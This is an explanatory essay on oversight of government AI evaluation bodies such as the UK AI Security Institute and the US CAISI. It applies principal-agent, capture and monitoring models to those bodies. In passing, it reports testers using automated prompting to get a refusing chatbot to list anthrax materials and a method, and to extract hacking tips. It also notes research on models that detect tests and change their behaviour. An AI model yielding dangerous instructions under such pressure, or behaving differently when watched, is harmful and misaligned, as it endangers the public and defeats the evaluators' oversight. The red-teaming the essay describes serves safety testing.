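# How legislatures and the public can monitor government AI evaluation bodies

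## Government AI evaluation bodies and who oversees them

A government AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, other risks, or weaknesses in their developers' safeguards. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US has the much smaller Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It also began as an AI Safety Institute, and press reports since October 2026 call it CAISSI. The European Union's AI Office tests models too, though it is also a regulator.

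Ministers, legislators and the public rely on what these bodies find, but hardly any of them could repeat the work. Economists and political scientists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party gives a task to another that knows more about it and then has to judge from a distance whether the other is doing it. The worry is that something could divert an evaluation body from the job its government gave it without anyone outside noticing.

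### The first wave

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the model for government AI evaluation bodies to a taskforce that the UK government announced in April 2023 and turned into an institute around the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety that November. The US announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave. All were technical government bodies without regulatory powers, and their mandates covered the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general. A mandate is the task a government sets for a body in a statute, an order, a ministerial statement or a budget line. The institutes' main job was testing AI models, but they also did research, worked on standards and dealt with foreign counterparts.

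Early critics said that the institutes were too specialised, might duplicate existing standards bodies, and might lose their impartiality because they were close to industry. AISI has been close to industry from the start. According to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in 2026, it grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI now tests the models of all three companies.

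Singapore, Canada and France had also set up bodies by 2024, but Araujo and colleagues considered them too new or too different to include in the first wave. Australia now has an institute as well; it agreed in May 2026 to share research with AISI, as the UK's science department, DSIT, announced in *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

### One test, from access to report

A test begins when a developer agrees to give the body access to a model, usually before public release. No law in the UK or the US requires developers to agree. In 2025 the Commerce Department told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. A test's usefulness depends heavily on the terms of access, such as how long the testers have, which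 version of the model they get, and whether the developer has switched off the safeguards. Outsiders mostly cannot see those terms, and the government can remove what it has published. In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

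Next the testers try to get the model to do something it should not. The Indian Express described four AISI experts asking a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused, so the team ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and a method. Other tests measure what a model can do without being tricked. In one, the model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

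The meaning of this kind of test result depends mostly on how hard the team tried, which outsiders cannot see. AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. If it had stopped after three, it could have truthfully reported that it had found no way through, and readers could not have told whether the model was robust or the test half-hearted. AISI's researchers themselves do not learn how the companies train their leading models. They also study whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour, which would undermine a clean result however hard the team worked.

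The team then shares its results privately with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Publishing working instructions for exploiting the problem before the company has fixed it would be reckless. But the private exchange means that the developer sees the findings before the legislature does, and that outsiders cannot tell what changed between the first draft and the last.

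Government evaluation bodies make only some of their findings public, and the people who rely on those findings don't choose which ones are published. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the US with access, and it published findings six days later. But AISI keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. CAISI's model assessments stopped appearing in June 2026.

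### The chain of delegation

Formally, authority over an evaluation body runs from voters to a legislature, then to a minister or president, and then to the body. British voters elect the House of Commons, the Commons sustains a government, and a minister in that government answers for AISI. Much of what Parliament learns about the institute also comes through ministers. In a 2025 letter, Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised to keep both Houses informed of AISI's work.

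Oversight can stall at any of these links. AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it had no arm's-length board between itself and ministers. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, as Verdict reported in *The fall of DSIT*.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new business department. In September 2026, the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan asking for an update (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, because a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

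American voters elect Congress and the president separately, and both oversee CAISI. Congress sets its budget, and the president runs it, formally through the Commerce Secretary and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that houses it. The working arrangement may be different. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre, and that three of its senior staff were to move to the White House and report to them. The following month, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cited two anonymous former officials who said that the White House link was informal. If these accounts are right, a congressional committee that summons the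 formal overseer may be questioning someone who is not in charge of the centre in practice.

The chain from voters to the evaluation body is longer in the European Union. Voters elect the European Parliament and their national governments, which together choose the European Commission, and the AI Office is part of the Commission.

None of these oversight chains includes the developers, though an evaluation body cannot work without them. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, De Zoete told the Business and Trade Committee that no organisation outside the US had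 it, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. By October AISI again had early access to major US models. These accounts don't suggest that anyone was punishing AISI for a harsh finding, but a body that has lost access once has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it.

### The vocabulary of delegation

The *principal* delegates a task and the *agent* carries it out. When Parliament votes money for model testing, Parliament is the principal and AISI is the agent. One actor can be both; for example, the AI minister is Parliament's agent and AISI's principal.

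The agent has two advantages over the principal, hidden information and hidden action. *Hidden information* is what the agent knows and the principal does not, such as which attacks got past a model's safeguards. *Hidden action* is what the agent does, or fails to do, out of the principal's sight, such as giving up on an attack after three hours and recording the model as resistant. Both create *agency slack*, the room an agent has to act against its principal's wishes without detection or correction. For example, an evaluation body would have a lot of agency slack if it could drop its biological tests for a year before any committee noticed.

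Different people can use the room that slack creates. In *bureaucratic drift*, the agency departs from its mandate by its own choice, as when researchers pursue publishable work on chatbots' political influence and neglect the safeguard tests that ministers asked for. In *politicization*, the executive uses appointments, dismissals or instructions to move the agency towards the executive's preferences. A plausible example is the White House's removal of a new CAISI director within days of his hiring in April 2026. In *capture*, the agency serves the interests of those it examines, as it would if it let a developer remove an embarrassing finding in return for access to the next model. In *forum drift*, the overseers fail to do their job, as when a committee with a right to confidential test results never asks for them.

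Different problems at an evaluation body can look identical from outside. For example, Transformer reported that the administration halted CAISI's publications, which would be politicization. But outsiders would see the same halt if the staff had lost interest, a developer had objected, or the findings were too dangerous to publish. In that last case, CAISI might be doing its job properly. To tell these cases apart, an overseer has to know who made the decision and why.

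### What sets these bodies apart from regulators

A regulator's main decisions leave evidence. A company that loses its licence, for example, knows about the decision and can challenge it in court. Others can often check a regulator's technical work too. ABC News compared government AI evaluation to the work of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Anyone with enough money can buy the same car and repeat the crash test, but nobody can repeat a test on an unreleased AI model without the developer's consent.

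First-wave evaluation bodies produce little besides information, so their influence depends on other people believing their findings. Nobody in the US government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to act on what CAISI finds. Transformer reported that CAISI seemed to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government took the model offline, but to have had little influence on the decision. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer judged it more influential because its work feeds into other agencies and one of its senior staff also advises the prime minister.

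An evaluation body can drift from its purpose by not running a test, softening a finding or withholding a report. Outsiders may not notice, because no company loses a licence and no victim comes forward. Requiring the body to publish everything would not solve this, because some findings amount to instructions for an attack, and developers would be reluctant to share confidential details that the body would make public.

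Several of these bodies also lack *statutory footing*, meaning that no act of the legislature fixes their existence, duties or powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In the US, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write CAISI into law. Until such a law passes, the executive can rename the centre, move it or change its task without new legislation.

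Drift is movement away from a mandate, so a government that can rewrite the mandate can make almost any movement official. The British and American bodies both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. A statute would give legislators a fixed text to hold the body to, but it would not by itself make anyone listen. On Transformer's reading, the House bill would mostly let CAISI continue as it is, with more stability and a little more money.

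### Five bodies compared

| Body | Parent | Legal basis | Powers | Latest budget and staff | Formal overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | No founding statute; government announcement, 2023 | None over developers; voluntary access | £60m planned for 2026/27; about 100 staff | Minister for AI |
| US: CAISI | Commerce Department, within NIST | No founding statute; executive action, 2023 | None over developers; voluntary access | $10m for fiscal 2026, plus about $5m from a loan; probably 30 staff or fewer | Commerce Secretary |
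| EU: AI Office | European Commission | EU AI Act | Regulator; also evaluates models | €46.5m in set-up funding (2024 figure) | European Commission |
| Japan: AISI | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Government decision, 2024 | No regulatory powers | Funding unclear as of 2024 | The Council |
| Canada: AISI | Federal innovation department | Government announcement, 2024 | Evaluations; no known regulatory powers | C$50m, a lump sum announced in April 2024 | Federal minister |

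The EU, Japanese and Canadian funding entries come from Araujo and colleagues and are two years old. Set-up funding and lump sums are also a poor guide to what a body can spend in a year. The American staff figure is an inference from Transformer's statement that AISI has more than three times as many people as the American body.

Published comparisons of the budgets of Britain's AISI and America's CAISI disagree, mainly because they use different periods. The official British plan, DSIT (2025), gives AISI £66m for 2025/26 and £60m for each of the next four years. CAISI received $10m in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At about $1.33 to the pound, £60m is $80m, which matches ABC News's statement that CAISI gets about one-eighth of its counterpart's annual budget. Transformer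 put the gap at almost six times. One can reproduce that ratio by using AISI's £66m for 2025/26 and adding half of a two-year, $10m federal loan to CAISI's budget.

The Indian Express compared £360m for AISI with about $10m for CAISI "this year", an apparent ratio of nearly fifty to one, but the figures cover different periods. The £360m is more than the whole British plan for the five years to March 2030, so it presumably includes earlier spending too, and comparing it with a single American year tells a legislator very little. AISI's budget has since become harder to determine, because in October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120m for the institute without stating the years it covers. If the money covers only the period to March 2030, it would raise the institute's annual budget by half or more.

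## Models of why agencies depart from their mandates

Political scientists and economists have modelled several ways an agency can depart from its mandate. Its overseers may notice the departure but fail to agree on a correction, or they may reward only the work they can count. The companies it deals with may control something it needs, or the overseers themselves may change. Most of these models describe American regulators or private firms, so they need some adjustment to fit an evaluation body. The numbers in the examples are invented.

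### Veto points

A legislature can know what an agency is doing, dislike it, and still be unable to stop it. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), traced this to *veto points*, the places in the law-making process where someone can block a change. A new American law normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. If an agency departs from the original law in a way that any one of the three prefers, that one will block the others' attempt to reverse it.

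Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how secretive an evaluation body is, where 0 means it publishes every finding and 10 means it publishes none. The legislature, treated as a single chamber, would like 4, the president 8, and the body's own leaders 9. An earlier law set the mandate at 4. Everyone prefers the option closest to their own position, the legislature writes the bills, and anyone indifferent between a bill and the status quo accepts the bill.

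The body moves first. If it settles at 6, the legislature would like to restore 4, but the president prefers 6 and would veto the bill. The president would welcome a bill that moved the body to 7, but the legislature would reject it. The body can therefore stay safely at 6, or at any other point from 4 to 8. If it goes to 9, both branches want it lower. The president is as happy with 7 as with 9, since each is one step from 8, so the legislature can pass a bill at 7. The body's leaders prefer 8 to 7, so they stop at 8.

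American legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds majority. Suppose the *override pivot*, the legislator whose vote decides an override, is at 6 and so is as happy with 4 as with 8. If the body chooses 8, the legislature can now restore 4 over the president's objection, so the body chooses 6 instead.

| Body's choice | Final position if no override is possible | Final position with an override pivot at 6 |
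|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 4 |

In a well-known 1990 model of this type by John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan, an agency acts first and the elected branches then decide whether to respond. Bershteyn (2004), in *An Article I, Section 7 Perspective on Administrative Law Remedies*, lists the usual assumptions of such models: policy lies on a single line, people want the outcome nearest to their own position, and everyone knows the rules and everyone else's preferences. *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy*, a review of the wider literature on political control, argues that the standard approach in that literature has become limiting and even misleading in important respects. For evaluation bodies, the least realistic assumption is probably complete information. A committee that cannot see how many findings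 a body withholds does not know whether the body is at 4 or at 8. The model therefore describes the best case for the legislature, in which it has found out everything, and even then it may be unable to change what the body does.

McCubbins and colleagues showed that a legislature can have this trouble even without a president. In their example, three legislators decide a policy with two dimensions, such as how strict pollution rules are and how far they favour established factories. One of the three controls which bills come to a vote, and she and a colleague pass a law over the third member's opposition. The agency then adopts a different policy, which stays in force unless a new bill passes. The best bill she can now pass needs the vote of the member she defeated, and it leaves her worse off than the original law did. The original law is not restored, even though all three legislators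 saw what the agency did and their preferences have not changed.

McCubbins and colleagues' real case was American air pollution policy. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, courts required the regulator to prevent significant deterioration of air quality. They concluded that Congress could not recover the policy it had chosen in 1970 and could only change how the regulator made decisions, as it did in 1977. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate their argument, and courts caused the original shift. But it does show a legislature failing to undo a change that had happened in full view.

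An agency may be able to depart from its mandate even without a friendly president. Wikisum's *Shipan*, a page of graduate students' notes, summarises a later model in which a committee has to start any bill and the whole chamber can then amend it. Suppose the committee's preferred policy is at 6 on a scale and the chamber's is at 4. The committee knows that the chamber will amend any bill to 4, which is as far from 6 as 8 is. So it has no reason to act against an agency whose policy is anywhere between 4 and 8, and a majority of legislators can be unhappy for years without getting a vote. The preferences of the committee that oversees an evaluation body therefore matter as much as those of the legislature.

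How much room veto points give an agency to depart from its mandate depends on the constitution. A British government normally has a majority in the Commons and can redirect AISI without a law, so AISI would have few disagreements between its overseers to exploit. Changing the EU's AI Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and most national governments, which may give the AI Office more room. CAISI has no founding statute, so Congress has no legal mandate to restore. But Congress has to pass budgets, and McCubbins and colleagues pointed out that legislators can easily attach conditions that stop an agency from spending money on a particular activity.

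The model of McCubbins and colleagues also assumes that the agency and the politicians interact only once. An evaluation body must ask for money every year, so its overseers may be able to punish it later for a decision they cannot reverse now. A body that expects this may stop well short of 8.

McCubbins and colleagues thought legislators do better to constrain an agency in advance than to rely on rewards, punishments and oversight, whether they check on the agency themselves ("police patrols") or wait for others to complain ("fire alarms"). The simplest constraint is a law that specifies exactly what the agency must do, but this works badly where knowledge changes quickly, as it does in AI testing. Legislators can instead regulate the agency's procedures. If an agency has to announce a change, hear from the people affected and give its reasons, it cannot present politicians with a finished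 decision, and supporters of the original law have time to object.

For an evaluation body, the equivalent might be a duty to tell a committee before dropping a category of tests. Lawmakers could also put the burden of proof on the body, for example by requiring it to publish findings unless it can justify withholding them. But these procedures only catch decisions, so they would miss a body that gradually tries less hard to break models' safeguards without ever deciding to.

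### Work that nobody can count

An agency can also depart from its mandate without having other goals. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. One of their examples was the debate over paying American teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Some teachers might also cheat, as a South Carolina teacher did in 1989 when she gave her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

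Ministers and legislators who oversee an evaluation body have a similar problem. They can count its reports but can't easily measure how hard its testers tried. A team with sixty hours could spend six hours on each of ten chatbots, the time AISI needed to get past one chatbot's safeguards, or three hours on each of twenty. Testing twenty produces twice as many reports, but each could miss a flaw that takes six hours to find.

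In the model, the principal pays the agent a fixed sum plus a reward, α, for each unit of measured output. If nobody can measure the other task at all, but the agent will still do some of it unrewarded, the best reward is:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder for the agent as they do more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much doing more of one task makes the other harder. r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of error in the measurement.

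If the two tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and the reward for reports should fall as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable. Suppose extra rigour is worth twice as much to the public as extra reports, and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂. The formula's numerator is then zero, so the principal should not reward reports at all, even if it can count them accurately.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved a stronger result for jobs in which the measured work is worthless without the unmeasured work. If workers can move effort freely between tasks in such a job, a fixed wage is better than any reward for measured output. AI testing comes close to this case, because a report is worth very little if nobody tried hard at the test. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and divide it as the principal asks. That seems plausible for researchers who chose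 a public job because they cared about the subject, but the result doesn't help overseers with staff who don't care.

The model predicts that an evaluation body judged by its output will publish more reports and put less work into each. This can happen even if the staff agree with the mandate and nobody conceals anything. Overseers who respond to a weak report by demanding more statistics could make the problem worse.

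The prediction reverses if doing more of the countable work makes the other work easier. C₁₂ is then negative, and rewarding reports is more worthwhile. This could happen in AI testing, because software that a team writes for routine tests may also help it with difficult ones. Whether speed and rigour compete probably varies with the kind of test.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. An evaluation body could have one team run standard tests on every new model, with targets for speed and coverage, and another team look for unexpected weaknesses, with no targets for reports. Their model is about individual pay, and they thought it best suited piece rates and commissions over short periods. Applying it to a public body means treating budgets, promotions and ministers' praise as wages, a reasonable comparison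 that they did not test.

### Capture and dependence on access

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and get regulators to run it for their benefit. A company with a lot to gain or lose from a decision has good reason to lobby, while members of the public who would each lose a little mostly do not. McNollgast's *The Political Economy of Law* describes a bleaker view from the public choice school, which applies economic analysis to politics. On that view, politicians essentially sell policy to the interest group that bids the most.

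In 1991 Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published a model of capture in which an agency learns something about a company that the legislature does not know. The company gains if the legislature stays ignorant, so it has a reason to reward the agency for keeping quiet, and the more it would lose from disclosure, the larger the reward it would be willing to offer. This account fits AI evaluation bodies better than Stigler's does, because they have few rules to offer companies but do hold information about them. A developer about to release an AI model, for example, might lose a lot from a single finding that the model's safeguards don't work.

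American health policy offers some evidence that agencies give more attention to people facing losses than a law's supporters intended. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined how the agency that ran Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, responded to comments on a reform of doctors' fees. The agency was more responsive to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to the groups Congress had wanted to help, although some researchers had expected the comment process to favour those groups. This falls well short of showing capture, since the doctors may have had better arguments, but it suggests that formal consultation does not reliably protect the people a law was meant to serve.

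A developer does not need to bribe an evaluation body that relies on voluntary access. A simple inequality, offered purely as an illustration, shows why. The body publishes a harsh finding only if:

V > p × L

V is what the body gains by publishing, for example in public trust. L is what it would lose if the developer stopped giving it models, and p is how much publishing raises the chance of that. The body publishes when V is greater than p times L. If V is 10 and L is 100, it publishes when it puts p below 10%. At 15% it doesn't publish, although the developer would most likely have kept cooperating. An investigator looking for a threat from the developer would find none, because the developer never has to make one.

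An evaluation body's loss when a developer withdraws access (L) is likely to be large, because only a few companies make the most capable models and testing one company's model reveals little about the flaws in another's. A law requiring developers to provide access would bring the probability of withdrawal after a bad report (p) close to zero. But p may be low even without a law, because a developer that withdraws gives up expert testing and has to explain why it left just after a bad report. An evaluation body that overestimates p could censor itself unnecessarily.

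Withholding a finding is sometimes the right choice, because the public also loses if the evaluation body can no longer test new models. Capture starts when the body gives access more weight, relative to publication, than the public would. Suppose that both value access at 100, but that publishing a finding is worth 20 to the public and only 10 to the body. If publishing carries a 15% chance of losing access, the expected loss is 15, so the public would want the finding published and the body would withhold it.

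Testers' career plans can add a personal loss from publishing, k, so that the body publishes only if V > p × L + k. Testers who hope to work for a developer may not want to embarrass it. But k can also be negative, because finding a serious flaw is a good way for testers to show developers their skill. The many staff departures to AI companies therefore don't prove capture. It would be stronger evidence if testers who wrote gentle reports got the jobs and equally skilled testers who wrote harsh ones did not.

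Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should restrict employees' outside activities most severely when their main work is hard to measure. An evaluation body that cannot easily tell a thorough test from a half-hearted one therefore has a good case for banning its testers from consulting for developers.

### When the principals change

An agency can follow its mandate and still end up in conflict with its overseers. In *coalitional drift*, the politicians who agreed on the mandate lose power, and their successors want something different. Suppose that an election moves the legislature from 4 to 7 on the line from 0 to 10, while the president stays at 8. The body is still at 4, as its mandate requires. The new legislature passes a bill at 7 and the president signs it, so the body loses its original task even though it did nothing wrong.

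In a 1989 commentary on the article by McCubbins and colleagues, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out that protecting a mandate from the agency that carries it out can expose the mandate to future politicians. If ministers can easily correct an evaluation body that departs from its mandate, the next government's ministers can use the same powers to abandon the original task. If the founders instead shield the body from ministers' control, its staff have more freedom to follow their own preferences.

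In Terry Moe's account of how politicians design agencies, as summarised by Wikisum, the winning side knows it may later lose power, so it favours structures that protect the agency from political control, even ones it would never choose on technical grounds alone. Opponents want an agency that politicians can direct, including through appointments. The founders of AISI and CAISI did not give them structures that protect against political control.

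Executives can change an agency's direction without a new law. Moe argued in 1985 that the public expects more of presidents than their formal powers allow them to deliver, so presidents put loyal people into agencies (politicization) and bring decisions into the White House (centralization). David Lewis added in 2008 that presidents have the most reason to politicize agencies whose views differ from their own, and less reason where losing expertise would damage work they need.

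Those arguments conflict when applied to an evaluation body. Good testers are hard to replace, so a president who wants reliable warnings of cyberattacks has a reason to leave them alone. But a president promoting a technology has a reason to avoid embarrassing findings about it, and may be able to redirect a body as small as CAISI by replacing its director and a few senior staff.

Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, used a model much like the one for veto points, except that the president acts first. Presidents can act quickly and without notice, and Congress must then find enough votes to reverse them. In the earlier example, a president at 8 could order the body to move from 4 to 6. The override pivot, at 6, would block any bill to move it back.

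That is exactly where the body would have gone by its own choice, so an overseer who knows only that it is now at 6 cannot tell whether it drifted there or the president pushed it. The timing of the change can help distinguish the two. A sudden change just after a new appointment or instruction suggests a push, especially if staff objected. A slow change under the same ministers, towards work that the staff enjoy, looks more like drift. The difference matters because the natural remedy for drift is tighter control by the executive, which would make a body that the executive has pushed even easier to push.

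Some people would say that an agency that yields to pressure from an elected government has not departed from its mandate. Voters elect governments partly to change what agencies do, so an agency that resists may be defying the voters. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) observe that Congress and the president both have a constitutional claim over the bureaucracy. Moe and Howell write that the president is "not Congress's agent" but an equal authority.

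*Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies* presents a formal model in which the legislature and the executive can both gain when the executive reviews an agency's proposals. The agency tries to weaken the effect of that review, and in doing so may propose policies that suit the legislature better.

This objection is convincing about priorities. A minister who openly moves testers from one risk to another is changing the mandate, and overseers should then judge the body against the new one. The objection is much weaker about results, because winning an election entitles a government to decide which safeguards a body tests but has no bearing on whether those safeguards work. Secretly softening or burying a finding also undermines the legislature's claim over the agency, since legislators can't contest a change they don't know about. A legislature could accept the executive's right to redirect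 an evaluation body and still insist that ministers give their instructions in writing and let testers report what they found.

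## Models of how legislatures and the public monitor agencies

A legislature can keep an agency to its mandate without watching everything the agency does, as long as departures don't pay. In the simplest account of deterrence, an agency stays within its mandate if:

d × F ≥ g

A penalty deters an agency from departing from its mandate if dF ≥ g, where g is what the agency would gain by departing, d is the probability that its overseers would find out, and F is the penalty they would then impose. Suppose an evaluation body would gain 10 by dropping a tedious set of biological tests, because its staff could do research they enjoy more. If a committee has a 20% chance of noticing, it needs a penalty of at least 50 to deter the body. If it raises that chance to 40%, a penalty of 25 is enough. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented, except where they come from a named source.)

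An overseer with no usable penalty deters nothing, even if detection is certain, because d × F is zero when F is zero. Some penalties that look severe are nearly useless because overseers would not carry them out. A committee that wants more biological tests could threaten to cut the budget of the body that neglects them, but the cut would probably lead to even fewer tests. Suppose the cut would be a penalty of 50, and the body's staff think there is a one-in-ten chance that the committee would make it. The expected penalty is then only 5, so the body would drop the tests even if it were sure the committee would notice.

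Milder penalties may work better because overseers are more willing to use them. Gailmard (2009) points out in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* that congressional committees can reward or punish officials without touching their budgets. Earlier research found that senior officials care a great deal about avoiding embarrassment before a committee, because such embarrassment makes it harder for them to manage their staff and deal with outsiders. Feinstein also argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight significantly affects what agencies do. A bad hearing should worry an evaluation body more than most agencies, since an evaluation body has little influence unless people believe its findings, but a committee can only embarrass it over problems the committee has found out about.

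The public has almost no way to penalize an evaluation body directly. Voters can remove a government, but few are likely to base their vote on how well it tests AI models. Journalists, researchers and campaigners contribute mainly by raising d, the chance that someone who can realistically impose a penalty hears about a problem.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators can look for problems themselves or wait for others to report them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called these approaches police patrols and fire alarms. Police patrols include audits, hearings and regular reports. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators investigate after an affected group, a journalist or a whistleblower brings them a problem. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that this takes less of legislators' time and effort, so a Congress that seems to neglect oversight may be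 relying on others to find problems.

Police patrols take time that legislators could spend on other things. They can also defeat the purpose of delegation, because a committee that repeated all of AISI's tests would not need AISI. But a patrol can check just a sample. If an auditor with security clearance thoroughly checked the records of one test in five, chosen at random, each half-hearted test would have a 20% chance of being detected. That would be enough to deter half-hearted testing whenever the penalty was at least five times the gain.

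Legislators can instead rely on the agency's own reports, but the agency may leave out whatever would embarrass it. Outsiders are less likely to protect the agency, but they may mislead legislators for reasons of their own. Lupia and McCubbins's *Learning from Oversight* (1994) reports that some scholars thought experts would systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounted to giving it up. Others thought legislators had enough tools to prevent this.

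### When legislators can learn from a complaint

In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) treated the dispute as a question of when a legislator can learn from an informant who might be lying. In their formal model, an agency proposes a policy change, and the legislator does not know whether it would suit her. An informant who does know tells her that the proposal is better or worse for her than the existing policy. With probability v, a third party (the *verifier*) then reveals the truth, and an informant exposed as a liar incurs a penalty, t. The legislator can also spend resources to investigate for herself before she accepts or rejects the proposal.

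The informant's expected penalty for lying is t × v. Suppose that policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, t is 0.5 in the same units, and v is 20%, so the expected penalty is 0.1. If the proposal is less than 0.1 away from the existing policy, the informant would gain less from lying than the expected penalty, and so tells the truth. The informant may still lie about a bigger change. When the informant says that the proposal is better, the legislator therefore cannot be sure that it is, but she can rule out a small change for the worse.

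Four conditions help a legislator learn from an informant. Two are a chance that the informant's claims will be checked and a penalty for lying. The third is similar preferences, because an informant who wants what she wants has little reason to mislead her. The fourth is that the informant has visibly gone to great effort or expense to act, which suggests that the matter means a lot to them. Lupia and McCubbins found that, apart from a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but that a legislator learns nothing from an informant if all four are missing.

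Legislators can create some of these conditions by encouraging informants with opposed interests to compete, so that each has a reason to expose the other's lies. Lupia and McCubbins thought American lobbying already worked partly this way, because interest groups compete for legislators' limited time and may lose their access if a legislator catches them exaggerating.

In the formal model, the informant always knows the truth, but real critics are often guessing, so a legislator also has to consider how often a critic complains when nothing is wrong. Suppose 20 out of 100 evaluation bodies have drifted from their mandates. A habitual critic complains about 18 of those 20 and 48 of the other 80. Only 18 of the 66 complaints concern real drift, so a complaint raises the probability of drift from 20% to about 27%. A more selective critic complains about the same 18 bodies but only 8 of the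 other 80, so a complaint raises the probability to 18 in 26, or about 69%.

The general formula, known as Bayes's rule, is:

P(drift after a complaint) = P(drift) × P(complaint if drift) / P(complaint)

A third kind of critic is careful but rarely hears anything, and complains in 9% of cases of drift and 1% of other cases.

| Critic | Complains if the body has drifted | Complains if it has not | Probability of drift after a complaint | Probability of drift after silence |
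|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Selective | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Poorly informed | 9% | 1% | 69% | 19% |

A complaint from the poorly informed critic is as convincing as one from the selective critic, because both are nine times as likely to complain when there is drift as when there isn't. But the legislator can almost stop worrying if the selective critic says nothing, whereas silence from the poorly informed critic leaves her knowing about as much as she did before.

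### Fire alarms and unpublished findings

Most outsiders who watch an evaluation body are in the position of the poorly informed critic. They cannot object to a finding that the body never published, or notice that it gave up on a test after three hours. A year without complaints about AISI or CAISI should therefore give a committee little reassurance. Lupia and McCubbins assumed that the agency had made a proposal that everyone could see, but a dropped test is not a proposal, and outsiders may never learn of it.

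The developer of a tested AI model knows about the findings, but it has no reason to complain about a report that is too gentle. Suppose a developer would bring 80% of overly harsh findings to a minister's attention, while only 2% of overly gentle ones would come to light. If the penalty for a discovered mistake is 10, the body's expected penalty is 8 for an overly harsh finding and 0.2 for an overly gentle one. When its testers are unsure how serious a flaw is, the body can therefore expect a smaller penalty if it calls the flaw minor. Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints from affected parties, could lead an evaluation body to favour the companies it examines, even if every complaint from the developer was accurate.

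Competition between informants would help only if someone with opposing interests knew as much as the developer. In pollution policy, factories and environmental groups can both measure chimney emissions. A rival AI company might welcome a harsh report on its competitor, but it doesn't know what the testers found. The people a dangerous AI model might harm know even less, and they would struggle to connect their injury to a test dropped years earlier.

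The courts are unlikely to fill the gap. Lupia and McCubbins note that Americans suing a federal agency must generally show actual damage to their own interests, although some environmental laws let people sue on broader grounds. A citizen could hardly show that an unpublished report had damaged her interests.

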